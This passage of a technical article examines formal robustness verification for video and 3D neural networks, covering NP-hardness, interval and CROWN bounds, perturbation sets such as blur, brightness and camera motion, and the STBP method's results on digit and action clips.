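With k unstable neurons, the exact method may have to consider 2ᵏ cases. Suppose 1% of the neurons in a layer with 8 filters are unstable. A single frame of 28 by 28 pixels then has 63 unstable neurons and up to 9 × 10¹⁸ cases. Four frames have 251 unstable neurons and up to 4 × 10⁷⁵ cases. If the number of unstable neurons grows in proportion to the number of frames, doubling the frames squares the maximum number of cases.

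A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely, because verification is NP-hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard, but that a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly.

Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and two more for each variable to detect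 values between 0 and 1. Its first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, so finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, the network has only 700 hidden neurons.

This result concerns the worst case, which already occurs in small networks that don't take images. In practice, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty. Relusplitter, a program also in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. This makes the same property harder to verify on the same inputs.

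Larger networks show the same effect. Ladner and colleagues report tests on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, with ε = 2/255, verification exceeded the 1,000-second limit on 658 of 10,000 images for a seven-layer network and on 1,433 for a wider version. Both networks took images of the same size, so extra pixels cannot account for the difference.

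### Wider intervals

In the first layer, a neuron's sum can move up or down by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A 3 by 3 filter on a grey image has 9 weights, and a filter that also spans three frames has 27. If each weight has size 0.1, the sum can move by 0.9ε with the image filter and 2.7ε with the video filter. The increase is often smaller because programs usually start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs. Under the usual rule for starting weights, three times as many inputs make the range about 1.7 times as wide.

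A wider range also makes a neuron more likely to be unstable. The first layer's intervals are still exact, because each pixel in a ball can move in whichever direction raises the sum. They first become loose in the second layer, where interval arithmetic doesn't account for the pixels that neurons share.

For example, suppose a clip has one pixel per frame, and each pixel can change by up to ε. The first layer calculates the difference between each pair of neighbouring frames, and the second layer adds up the differences. The total equals the last pixel minus the first, so it can move by at most 2ε in either direction. Interval arithmetic bounds the movement of each difference separately at 2ε and adds the bounds, which gives 30ε for 16 frames (15 differences) and 60ε for 31 frames. The excess over the true limit grows linearly with the number of frames.

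Each layer also multiplies the interval widths, so they can grow exponentially with the number of layers, though not with the number of frames. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 2.7, the possible movement is 2.7ε after one layer, 7.3ε after two and almost 20ε after three. With flat filters whose weights add up to 0.9, the possible movement is only 0.7ε after three layers.

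Varghese and colleagues write that independent changes in each frame make the bounds grow exponentially or polynomially, at a rate of O(Dᵈ), where D is the number of frames and d is the input dimension. For their smallest clip, which has 5 frames of 8 by 8 pixels, this would be 5³²⁰, a number with 224 digits. Their formula for the first layer contradicts this, because it is a sum with one term for each independent change, so doubling the number of terms of similar size only doubles the result. If the filter spans three frames, a longer clip doesn't change a neuron's range.

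The expression would be roughly right if d were the number of layers and every filter spanned the whole clip, so "polynomially" is defensible for a network of fixed depth, but "exponentially" is not. The paper's measurements also suggest modest growth. When the disturbance had to repeat across the frames of a ten-frame clip, the first layer's bounds became only about 1.2 times as tight.

### The volume of the ball

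When ε is below one half, a video's ball has a smaller volume than an image's, because a ball in n dimensions has volume (2ε)ⁿ and a video has a larger n. With ε = 1/255, the volume is about 10⁻¹⁶⁵¹ for one frame of 28 by 28 pixels and 10⁻⁶⁶⁰³ for four. Varghese and colleagues could prove robustness only for very small values of ε, and one of their explanations is that a video's ball has a larger volume, which is incorrect for such values.

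The choice of units can reverse the trend. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ε becomes 1, and the volume rises from 2⁷⁸⁴ for the image to 2³¹³⁶ for the clip. Changing the units doesn't change which clips are in the ball, so the volume cannot explain why a proof succeeds or fails.

Suppose a simple classifier computes the correct class's lead over its rival as a weighted sum of the pixel values. The limit on the provable ε is then the lead divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With a lead of 0.5 and 784 weights of size 0.01, the limit is 0.064, or about 16 levels of brightness. With four frames and the same lead and weight size, the limit falls to about 4 levels. But if the classifier averages the four frames, each pixel gets a quarter of the weight, and the limit stays at about 16 levels.

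More frames reduce the provable ε only if the network's total sensitivity grows faster than the top class's lead over the others. For any one network, robustness is harder to prove when all frames can change than when only one can, because the larger set of possible inputs contains the smaller one. Between networks, the one with the larger input can have higher or lower certified accuracy. Using intervals and ε = 0.001, Varghese and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 1.2% on digit clips with 320 values and 53.2% on digit clips with 7,840. On brain scans, it was 19.77% for 32,768 voxels and zero for 262,144.

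Varghese and colleagues also point out that each neuron in a 3D convolution combines more values, which loosens the bounds. This explanation fits the arithmetic much better than one based on volume.

### Independent changes

The resources needed for verification depend more on how many ways the input can vary independently than on how many pixels it has. If each frame of the 16-frame clip can only become brighter or darker as a whole, the perturbation set needs 16 generators instead of 602,112, and they take 39 MB instead of 1.45 TB. The full ball around four small grey frames takes the same amount of memory.

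A perturbation set with fewer variables also leaves fewer cases to check. For example, one layer might have 40 unstable neurons. If the perturbation set has a single variable, such as the brightness of the whole clip, each neuron switches on or off at most once as the variable increases, so there are at most 41 cases. With two variables there are at most 821. With 40 or more independent variables, all 2⁴⁰ cases are possible.

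Some very large networks in competition benchmarks have few inputs. Kaulen and colleagues list one with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs. Its first part takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and generates a picture of a road scene. Its second part uses the picture to estimate that distance. The picture has thousands of pixels, but they can vary in only five independent ways.

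A benchmark can also lose the advantage of having few input variables. In MetaRoom, which tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when a camera moves slightly, the movement is a single variable. The competition version instead gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own interval. These intervals allow many images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier has to cover them all.

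A network with few input variables can still be hard to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The inputs cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, so many neurons can switch between active and inactive. For video, assuming that a disturbance repeats across frames reduces the number of variables, but the changes to the input may still be large.

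### What image verifiers handle

The image benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, show what developers currently consider a reasonable challenge for image networks. The table lists some of those from 2026, with the average time limit per problem.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
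| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 h |

The last network takes twice as many values as 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels. But a network can be on the list even if no tool can solve its problems. The VGG16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so image size is a poor guide to how hard each property is to verify.

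The tests on specially trained networks are better evidence of what tools can do. They covered 60,000 verification tasks on small colour images, and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, finished 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. The other 2,994 ran out of time and took 35 days of computation in total. A clip of 30 colour frames of 32 by 32 pixels has as many values as 30 CIFAR-10 images, and verifying a ball around the clip means accounting for changes to all of them at once.

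α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It calculates bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. NNV came fifth both times, and its sound methods run only on ordinary processors. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

None of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition used video or volumetric input. The closest was a set of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from a series of sensor readings. Another benchmark involved video streaming, but its networks set the transmission rate and never process the frames. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, including a new one, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, that apparently combines several kinds of input, which might include video. Ladner and colleagues do not label any of the others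 as video or volumetric.

Image verifiers can, in principle, handle video. Stacking the frames as extra channels turns a 3D convolution into a 2D one with many zero weights. A tool that accepts 2D convolutions could then process the network, but the number of values and neurons would stay the same.

### CROWN on a small clip

One reported attempt to use an image verifier's method on video failed. CROWN, the method α,β-CROWN builds on, bounds each neuron above and below with linear expressions in the input values. It finds these expressions by working backwards through the network, replacing each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below. Because the expressions record which pixels the neurons share, CROWN would find the correct limit of 2ε in the example with frame-to-frame changes.

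Varghese and colleagues left CROWN out of their comparison because it ran out of memory on every network, even the one for clips of 5 frames with 8 by 8 pixels. Those clips have only 320 values, and the computer had two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

CROWN needs a lot of memory because, to bound every neuron in one layer, it may need a coefficient for each pairing with a neuron in an earlier layer. If two layers each have 16 filters at full resolution, the smallest clip gives 5,120 neurons per layer and about 26 million coefficients, which take 105 MB. One of the GPUs could hold more than 400 such sets of coefficients, so a single clip should fit easily. Processing all 1,000 test clips at once would take 105 GB, more than both GPUs have together. Varghese and colleagues do not report how many clips they processed at a time, so this is only a possible explanation.

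The competition is further evidence that the set-up caused the failure. To make the CIFAR-100 benchmark harder, its creators removed the images that CROWN alone could prove robust, so they must have run CROWN on networks with 3,072 inputs and up to 19 convolutional layers. Longer clips could still exceed the limit, since the same two layers would need almost 1 TB in dense form for a single clip of 30 colour frames of 32 by 32 pixels.

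CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses intervals for the intermediate layers and works backwards only from the class scores. For ten classes, it needs only a few rows of coefficients at a time. It ran on all the networks that Varghese and colleagues tested. At ε = 0.001, it raised certified accuracy over intervals alone from 53.2% to 87.4% on the ten-frame digit clips, and from 19.77% to 71.75% on the smaller brain scans. Each digit clip took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.005 for intervals alone. Both methods covered the same ball on the same networks, so the whole improvement came from tighter bounds.

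## Which changes to a video should a guarantee cover?

Few real disturbances change every pixel independently in every frame, as an L-infinity ball allows. Dirt on a lens stays in one place for the whole clip, and a change in exposure makes every pixel darker or brighter together. Researchers have therefore defined other perturbation sets with far fewer free variables. The table gives the number of free variables for a clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 by 112 pixels.

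| Change | Possible cause | Free variables |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every frame | Sensor noise, or an attacker who controls every pixel | 602,112 |
| Independent noise in two known frames | Brief interference | 75,264 |
| The same noise in every frame | Dirt on the lens | 37,632 |
| The same noise in a 10 × 10 patch on one object | A sticker | 300 |
| One change of camera position and angle | A badly aligned mount | 6 |
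| One brightness change for all frames | Exposure | 1 |
| One kind of blur, equally strong in all frames | Shake or poor focus | 1 |

The small numbers apply only if the user knows where the disturbance is. If the noise could be in any two of the 16 frames, the verifier needs a proof for each of 120 pairs. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 10,609 possible positions in a frame. A guarantee can also cover changes to something other than the pixels, such as the optical flow (the estimated motion between frames), which Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) alter in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*.

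Varghese and colleagues placed patches on objects by running an object detector that draws a box around each object in each frame, then allowing changes only inside the boxes. Their main results go up to ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. A real sticker can turn a white pixel black, which requires ε = 1, so these patches are more like a faint stain.

### Sets inside other sets

If every clip in set A also belongs to set B, a proof for B also covers A, and a counterexample in A is also a counterexample in B. However, a proof for A does not cover the rest of B, and a counterexample in B may lie outside A.

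The noise, patch and brightness sets in the table all lie inside the ball if they change no value by more than ε, so one proof for the ball covers them all. But verifiers can usually prove robustness only for very small balls. A proof at ε = 1/255 does not cover a clip that becomes 20 levels brighter, even though this change has only one free variable.

A proof that covers a smaller set of changes can miss errors that other changes cause. The brightening neuron from the first section, for example, measures how much a pixel brightens between two frames. This difference stays the same if both values change by the same amount, but independent changes can raise or lower it. A network built only from such differences is therefore completely robust to noise that repeats in every frame, but flicker may still fool it.

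Varghese and colleagues first write that repeated noise "reduces the effective adversarial degrees of freedom", but later that it creates a "strictly more powerful adversary" than independent noise. These statements are incompatible, and only the first follows from their definitions, which limit each change to ε, force some changes to be equal and set others to zero. The last two rules only remove clips from the set the attacker can choose from, so at the same ε they cannot make the attacker stronger.

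They also prove that linking two pixels tightens a neuron's bounds when the pixels' weights have opposite signs. On clips of human actions at ε = 0.0001, confining the changes to patches raised certified accuracy from 48.6% to 61.9%.

They use the mistaken statement to help explain why they could prove robustness only at smaller ε than researchers usually report for still images. But noise that repeats across ten frames of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 free variables, as many as independent noise on one such image. The attacker has no extra freedom, so the cause of the smaller ε must be the networks or loose bounds.

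### Brightness and blur

As long as no pixel reaches pure black or white, a common brightness change is a star set with one generator.

Blur is more complicated because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours. The weights form a small grid called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, introduce a variable z for the strength of the blur. Every weight changes linearly with z, from no blur at z = 0 to the full blur at z = 1. For diagonal camera shake over three pixels, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two neighbours on the diagonal each have a weight of z/3. If the centre pixel is 0.3 and those neighbours are 0.9 and 0.6, the new value is 0.3 + 0.3z.

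Because convolution is linear, the same holds for the whole image:

altered image = original + z × (fully blurred image − original)

This is again a star set with a single generator, and it is exact. Brückner and Lomuscio implement it by adding a layer before the network to turn z into the full altered image. An ordinary verifier can then check the combined network, whose only input is z. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the range of z into shorter intervals and checks each one separately. Using 100 intervals creates only 100 small problems, whereas halving the range of every variable in the 16-frame ball would create 2⁶⁰²¹¹².

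They tested blur, sharpening and camera shake on several image classifiers. The largest was ResNet18, with 11.7 million parameters, which they tested on 50 small colour photographs that it classified correctly. With a 3 by 3 box blur, which averages all nine pixels, they proved robustness at every strength for 32 of the 50. With a 9 by 9 blur they proved it for 10, or for 46 when they limited the strength z to 0.2. Sharpening was much less harmful, and they proved robustness for 40 photographs even with a 9 by 9 kernel at full strength. Each set of 50 images took between one and just over four hours.

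The verifier found a counterexample for every remaining photograph, and each counterexample is an image that the kernel can produce. Many of the failures are unsurprising because a 9 by 9 blur covers more than a quarter of the width of these 32-pixel photographs.

They also tried an earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which covers every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. It proved none of 197 test cases, even for 3 by 3 kernels. Its counterexamples usually reveal little about blur, because a single kernel cannot brighten or darken each pixel independently.

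With the one-variable method, however, a proof for nine-pixel shake at every strength does not cover five-pixel shake. At half strength, the method mixes the sharp image with the full smear, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter smear. The share of cases that can be proved also depends on the direction of the shake. On handwritten digits, with nine-pixel shake at full strength, the verifier proved 36 of 45 cases for one direction and only 13 for another.

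All these tests used still images, but the mathematics extends easily to video. If the blur can vary from frame to frame, a 16-frame video needs 16 variables.

Some kinds of blur are not linear in their parameters. *veriFIRE* (2026) is a case study of a wildfire detector whose sensor produces blur that depends on four numbers: two offsets, the spread and the brightness of the target. The researchers trained a small network to approximate the manufacturer's formula and placed it in front of the detector. The proof covers this approximation, so applying the proof to the sensor depends on the researchers' judgement that the approximation error is negligible compared with sensor noise.

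### Camera motion

A small camera movement can change pixel values a lot. If the view shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a black sign can turn white. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball around the original image would need radius ε = 1 to include this change. That ball contains every possible image, so the verifier has to check a range of camera movements instead.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for still images of flat scenes, such as road signs and runways. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. It moves a point at (u₀, v₀) to a new horizontal position

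u = (h₁u₀ + h₂v₀ + h₃) / (h₇u₀ + h₈v₀ + h₉)

The vertical position has the same denominator. The nine coefficients depend on the camera's three position coordinates and three angles, and the division creates perspective. Changing one angle moves different parts of the image by different amounts. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels turns 5° sideways, the new centre pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away in the original image, while a pixel 50 pixels from the centre can take its value from a point 11.4 pixels further out.

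The program needs upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value for every angle in the range. It tests some angles and fits straight lines to the results, but the value might cross a line between two tested angles. To rule this out, the program calculates a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 at both 0° and 1°, and can change by at most 0.2 per degree. It could fall to 0.5 halfway between them, but no lower, so 0.5 is a valid lower bound for every angle in between. Where the possible error is too large, the program tests more angles. It then shifts the lines far enough that the bounds hold for every angle in the range.

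Batten and colleagues developed this procedure in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts within the image plane. Durand and colleagues extended it to perspective and made it faster, cutting the time per image from 910 seconds to 99 for rotations of up to 5° on small colour photographs. At 20°, their bounds were up to 7% tighter.

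They then passed the bounds to the verifier Venus and tested 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of images for which Venus proved robustness.

| Camera movement | Digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along x, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Movement along y, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
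| Movement along z, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For digits, 76% of cases had a proof for yaw up to 1°, but none did for yaw up to 10°. Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movement. The zeros for traffic signs are weaker evidence than they look, because 178 of the 600 runs reached the time limit. Some proofs may also be missing only because the straight-line bounds are an over-approximation.

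The method assumes that nothing blocks the view of the flat surface, which is often untrue in video of people or traffic. This assumption is unnecessary if the camera only turns and does not change position. If the camera can move differently in each frame, a 16-frame video has 96 variables, compared with six for a single image. A steady drift would need only six, one speed for each coordinate and angle.

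### Searching for the worst transformation

Another approach searches for the transformation that gives the correct class the smallest lead over its closest rival, without bounding pixels. Suppose the lead is 0.5 at every tested setting and can change by at most 10 per unit of the transformation's parameter. Each test then rules out an error within 0.05 on either side, so ten tests cover a range from 0 to 1. A grid needs about 100 tests for two parameters and a million for six. The number of pixels affects only the time each test takes, so the approach suits large networks and changes with few parameters.

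Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of search in GeoRobust, which looks for the worst combination of transformations such as rotation and scaling. A valid limit on the rate of change allows a finite number of tests to cover a continuous range, though the guarantee can be wrong if the limit is too low. Varghese and colleagues' objection that GeoRobust cannot guarantee soundness because nobody can try every possible transformation is therefore too broad.

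This danger also applies to H²V, the only method described here that researchers have applied to large video classifiers. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, reduce several parameters to one by following a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through a square or cube until it fills it. Each point on the curve corresponds to one combination of, say, rotation and scale. A short step along the curve can be a much larger step in the square, so an ordinary Lipschitz constant no longer works. The Hölder condition allows for this:

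|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ H × |s − t|^(1/n)

Here g is the lead, s and t are positions on the curve, n is the number of parameters and H is a constant. With two parameters, a step of 0.0001 along the curve counts as 0.01. The program uses this condition and the tested points to calculate a lower bound on the lead along the whole curve.

H²V estimates H and refines the estimate as it runs. If the estimate is too low, H²V can miss a narrow dip where the network gives a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which the method is provably sound. Outside these conditions they rely on heuristics, and they found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, including SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers are sound. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but it does not prove that any individual result is correct.

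H²V has been applied to image classifiers with up to 152 layers and to large 3D networks that classify long clips from Kinetics and UCF101, two collections of human actions. The paper reporting this work describes it as the first robustness validation of large 3D networks against geometric changes. These networks are far larger than the ones NNV has verified on video, but the H²V results cover rotation and scaling, while the NNV results cover a ball around each input. A result for one set of changes does not cover the other.

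### Disturbances in practice

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to list the disturbances that real video systems encounter. It includes 12 disturbances at five levels of severity. Six affect each frame separately: shot noise, rain, fog, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation. The other six involve several frames: motion blur, two types of compression, bit errors, lost data packets and a changed frame rate.

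The table shows the accuracy of I3D, one of the networks tested, averaged over the five levels. Kinetics clips are often recognisable from the scene alone, while recognising Something-Something V2 (SSV2) clips depends much more on motion.

| Disturbance | Kinetics subset | SSV2 subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Contrast | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Rain | 50.5% | 30.5% |
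| Shot noise | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| Motion blur | 56.5% | 36.3% |
| Bit errors | 59.4% | 44.3% |
| Changed frame rate | 68.9% | 49.0% |

The perturbation set should therefore depend on the task. Changing the frame rate hardly affects accuracy on Kinetics but lowers accuracy on SSV2 by almost ten percentage points. These figures are averages, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

Robustness to noise also doesn't ensure robustness to other changes. When Yi and colleagues added random noise to another network's training clips, its accuracy on Kinetics rose from 47.7% to 61.9% under shot noise. But its accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.7% under fog and from 43.0% to 28.2% under contrast changes.

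A later study, *A Large Scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, 2023), tested six models against 90 disturbances. Defocus and motion blur caused large drops in performance for every model shown.

Verification methods cover only part of these lists. Brightness and contrast each need one variable, and fog can be approximated by mixing the image with a uniform grey. Parameterised kernels can describe motion blur. Compression and lost packets do not fit any of the sets above, but some cases do not need a verifier. If a system uses only ten compression settings, running the network on all ten versions of a clip is a complete check for that clip. Lost packets are harder to check this way, because 40 packets that may each arrive or not give about a trillion versions.

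### Changes outside the set

A broader objection is that no predefined set of changes captures how real video varies. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) gives examples of neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to people but get very different confidence scores from an image classifier. Between two such frames, the object, the camera and the light may all change slightly at once, and no simple formula describes the result. Yi and colleagues also cite evidence that robustness to artificial disturbances does not imply robustness to natural ones.

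Combining sets of changes in one proof helps a little. Separate proofs for blur and noise do not cover a clip that has both. If the correct class leads by 0.5, and blur and noise can each reduce the lead by 0.3, the network withstands either one but may fail under both. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* presents VeriDou, which verifies robustness to both together. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues encode a wider class of coordinated changes as small networks placed in front of the original one. They verified 78% of 5,508 problems involving images, audio and healthcare data. These sets would still not cover snow or an unexpected object.

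A guarantee that the network's answer will stay the same applies only to altered clips in a specified set, so it remains true however many other changes are possible. Its usefulness depends on separate evidence that real disturbances stay inside that set, which a verifier cannot provide.

A good reason to prefer sets with physical parameters is that engineers can measure those parameters. They can measure how far a camera mount turns in flight, but they have no similar way to find the ε that covers the effects of rain in the evening. Even so, a measurable set may be too demanding for the network. Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, and could prove it robust to rotations of up to 1° on only 1% of the test images.

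## Does assuming that a disturbance repeats across frames make proofs easier?

Assuming that a disturbance repeats across frames does make proofs easier, but the direct gain measured so far is small. When Varghese and colleagues required noise to repeat across the frames of a digit clip, their bounds on the neurons became about 1.2 times as tight. They report much larger improvements in certified accuracy for their method, Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), but most of that improvement appears to come from other parts of the method, or from perturbation sets that are smaller for other reasons.

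### Merging repeated changes

STBP describes a disturbance by the change δᵢ that it makes to each value in the clip. The user can set three kinds of constraint:

- Bounded: δᵢ lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ.
- Shared: δᵢ = δⱼ for two chosen positions i and j.
- Fixed: δᵢ = 0.

To model noise that repeats in every frame, the user requires each pixel to change by the same amount in all frames. To confine the noise to one corner, the user also sets the change to zero for every pixel outside that corner.

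The program then merges all linked changes into one variable. In each neuron's sum, the coefficient of this variable is the total of the weights that the linked pixels had. For example, a filter might look at one pixel in three successive frames, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. The changes move the neuron's sum by

0.5δ₁ − 0.3δ₂ + 0.4δ₃

Let ε be 0.1. If the three changes are independent, the worst case raises the first and third values and lowers the second, which moves the sum by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12. If the change is the same in every frame, the expression becomes 0.6δ, and the sum can move by at most 0.06.

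In general, the lower and upper limits on a neuron's sum are

z ± (ε₁|α₁| + … + ε_q|α_q|)

Here z is the sum for the original clip, q is the number of variables left after merging, and each α is a total of merged weights. The r-th variable can add at most εᵣ|αᵣ| to the sum, which it does at one end of its range. Merging has removed every link between the variables, so they can all be at the ends that maximize the sum at once. The sum therefore cannot exceed the upper limit, and one permitted change reaches it. The lower limit follows by reversing all the signs.

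A narrower range can make a neuron stable. If the sum for the original clip is 0.08, independent noise can take it anywhere from −0.04 to 0.20, so the neuron is unstable. Repeated noise keeps the sum between 0.02 and 0.14, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

Assuming that noise repeats across frames helps only when weights with opposite signs cancel. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum can move by 0.12 whether or not the noise repeats. When the weights add up to zero, as in the brightening neuron, repeated noise has no effect on the sum.

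The shared constraint also fits some disturbances better than others, because it requires a pixel to change by the same amount in every frame. Dirt on a lens has this effect only if the scene is still. If a speck of dirt blocks 10% of the light, a pixel value of 0.8 falls by 0.08, but a value of 0.2 falls by only 0.02. When the scene behind the speck goes from bright to dark, these unequal changes lie outside the shared set, however large ε is.

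A small change to the method would cover this case. Let the variable a be the share of light that the speck blocks. If the original pixel values are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the sum changes by −a(0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₃). This is still one variable times a known number, so the limits are just as easy to find.

### Stickers on moving objects

A sticker on a car moves across the picture with the car. If the car moves two pixels to the right between frames, the user has to link pixel 10 in the first frame to pixel 12 in the second. The general formula from Varghese and colleagues allows this. Their simplified version, which adds up each filter's weights over time at every position, is correct only if the noise stays at the same pixels.

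*ST-Bench* (2026) provides object positions found by the detector YOLOv12 in UCF-101, the collection of human action videos, and in a set of driving videos from Udacity. For each tracked object, a file lists the frames it appears in and the box around it in each frame. The boxes show where a patch can go, but not which pixels correspond from one frame to the next. For example, a car grows in the picture as it approaches, so the part of a sticker that fills one pixel may later fill four.

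The first release, from March 2026, is a 50 GB (approximate) alpha that its creators describe as work in progress. Its description mentions tracks and boxes but no trained networks or formal properties. A benchmark in the annual verification competition includes trained networks, formal properties and a time limit, so every tool attempts the same problems. Two teams that use only the boxes could train different networks and choose different values of ε, so their percentages would not be comparable.

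Detector errors change what a proof covers but do not make it unsound. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the perturbation set contains no changes to that pedestrian's clothes.

### What later layers lose

The first-layer limits are exact for each neuron separately, but STBP passes only these limits to the rest of the network and so discards most of the information about repetition.

The filter from the earlier example shows how much this can loosen the bounds. On a four-frame clip, it produces one sum from frames 1 to 3 and another from frames 2 to 4. Repeated noise moves both sums by 0.6δ, so if both neurons are active and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the noise cannot change the result. But STBP with intervals tracks a separate range of ±0.06 for each sum, so it gives the difference a range of ±0.12. Plain intervals with independent noise would give ±0.24.

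Varghese and colleagues compared the widths of the bounds at each layer of their network for ten-frame digit clips, with ε at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Intervals with repeated noise were about 1.20 times as tight as plain intervals after the first convolution. This advantage persisted in later layers but did not build up, with the factor staying between 1.16 and 1.23.

The gain could have been larger. If a filter spans three frames and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution around zero, assuming that the disturbance repeats makes the average range about 1.7 times narrower. The measured factor of 1.2 suggests that the trained weights usually had the same sign in successive frames, as one might expect for clips in which a digit hardly changes. A network that depends on motion would probably gain more.

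The researchers found that applying their formula again in later layers brings no further improvement, because each neuron has an independent interval after the first ReLU. The values in the network are still linked, but intervals can't represent the links. Star sets can preserve them, because a single generator in the VolumeStar that Tumlin and colleagues define can brighten the same pixel in every frame. In the subtraction example, the generator entries would cancel and give the exact answer. Using one generator for all frames would also cut the memory for the generators from 246 MB to 25 MB for the ten-frame digit clips. The NNV3 test on digit clips used independent noise, so it does not show how much sharing generators would help in practice.

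### Lipschitz constants instead of intervals

STBP can also bound all the later layers together with a single Lipschitz constant L. It calculates each layer's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector, and multiplies these norms to get L. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product needs no factor for it.

If the first layer has d neurons and none of their sums can move by more than r, the combined change has a length of at most √d × r. Each class score therefore stays within

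original score ± L × √d × r

With 10,000 first-layer neurons, r = 0.001 and L = 1, each score can move by at most 0.1.

The Lipschitz method can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. Suppose each layer maps two values a and b to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Such a layer only rotates and reflects vectors, so it never lengthens them. If all the ReLUs are active, intervals still widen by a factor of √2 in every layer, which makes them 8 times wider after six layers. The Lipschitz method widens the bound by √2 only once, however many layers follow. But if every layer copies its inputs, intervals are exact, and the Lipschitz bound is 100 times too wide with 10,000 neurons.

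The better method therefore depends on the network. Varghese and colleagues found that the Lipschitz version was the most effective of their sound methods, and they note that it suits networks whose training keeps the Lipschitz constant small.

Patches also help this version by limiting how many neurons change. If only 400 of the 10,000 neurons receive input from the patch, the combined change has a length of at most √400 × 0.001 = 0.02, so the score can move by at most 0.02. This benefit does not require the noise to repeat.

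### Results on digits and human actions

The video networks in the main experiments were small, with two or three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

| Task | Input clip | Classes | Clips tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digits | 5 grey frames, 8 × 8 | 10 | 1,000 | 93.1% |
| Large digits | 10 grey frames, 28 × 28 | 10 | 1,000 | 91.3% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 30 colour frames, 32 × 32 | 5 | 500 | 74.4% |
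| Driving (Udacity) | 30 colour frames, 32 × 32 | 3 | 1,123 | 84.2% |

For human actions, the researchers first trained a network on all 101 classes with frames of 256 by 342 pixels, and it reached 50.8% accuracy. They then kept only five classes and cut the number of pixels by a factor of more than 80. The certified results are for this easier task. Varghese and colleagues also mention a 3D version of ResNet-18 as their largest network, but their main results table doesn't include it.

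The next table gives certified accuracy for four of the tests. Both STBP columns are for the Lipschitz version.

| Clips | ε | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | STBP, whole frames | STBP, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digits | 0.001 | 1.2% | 69.96% | 63.0% | 79.5% |
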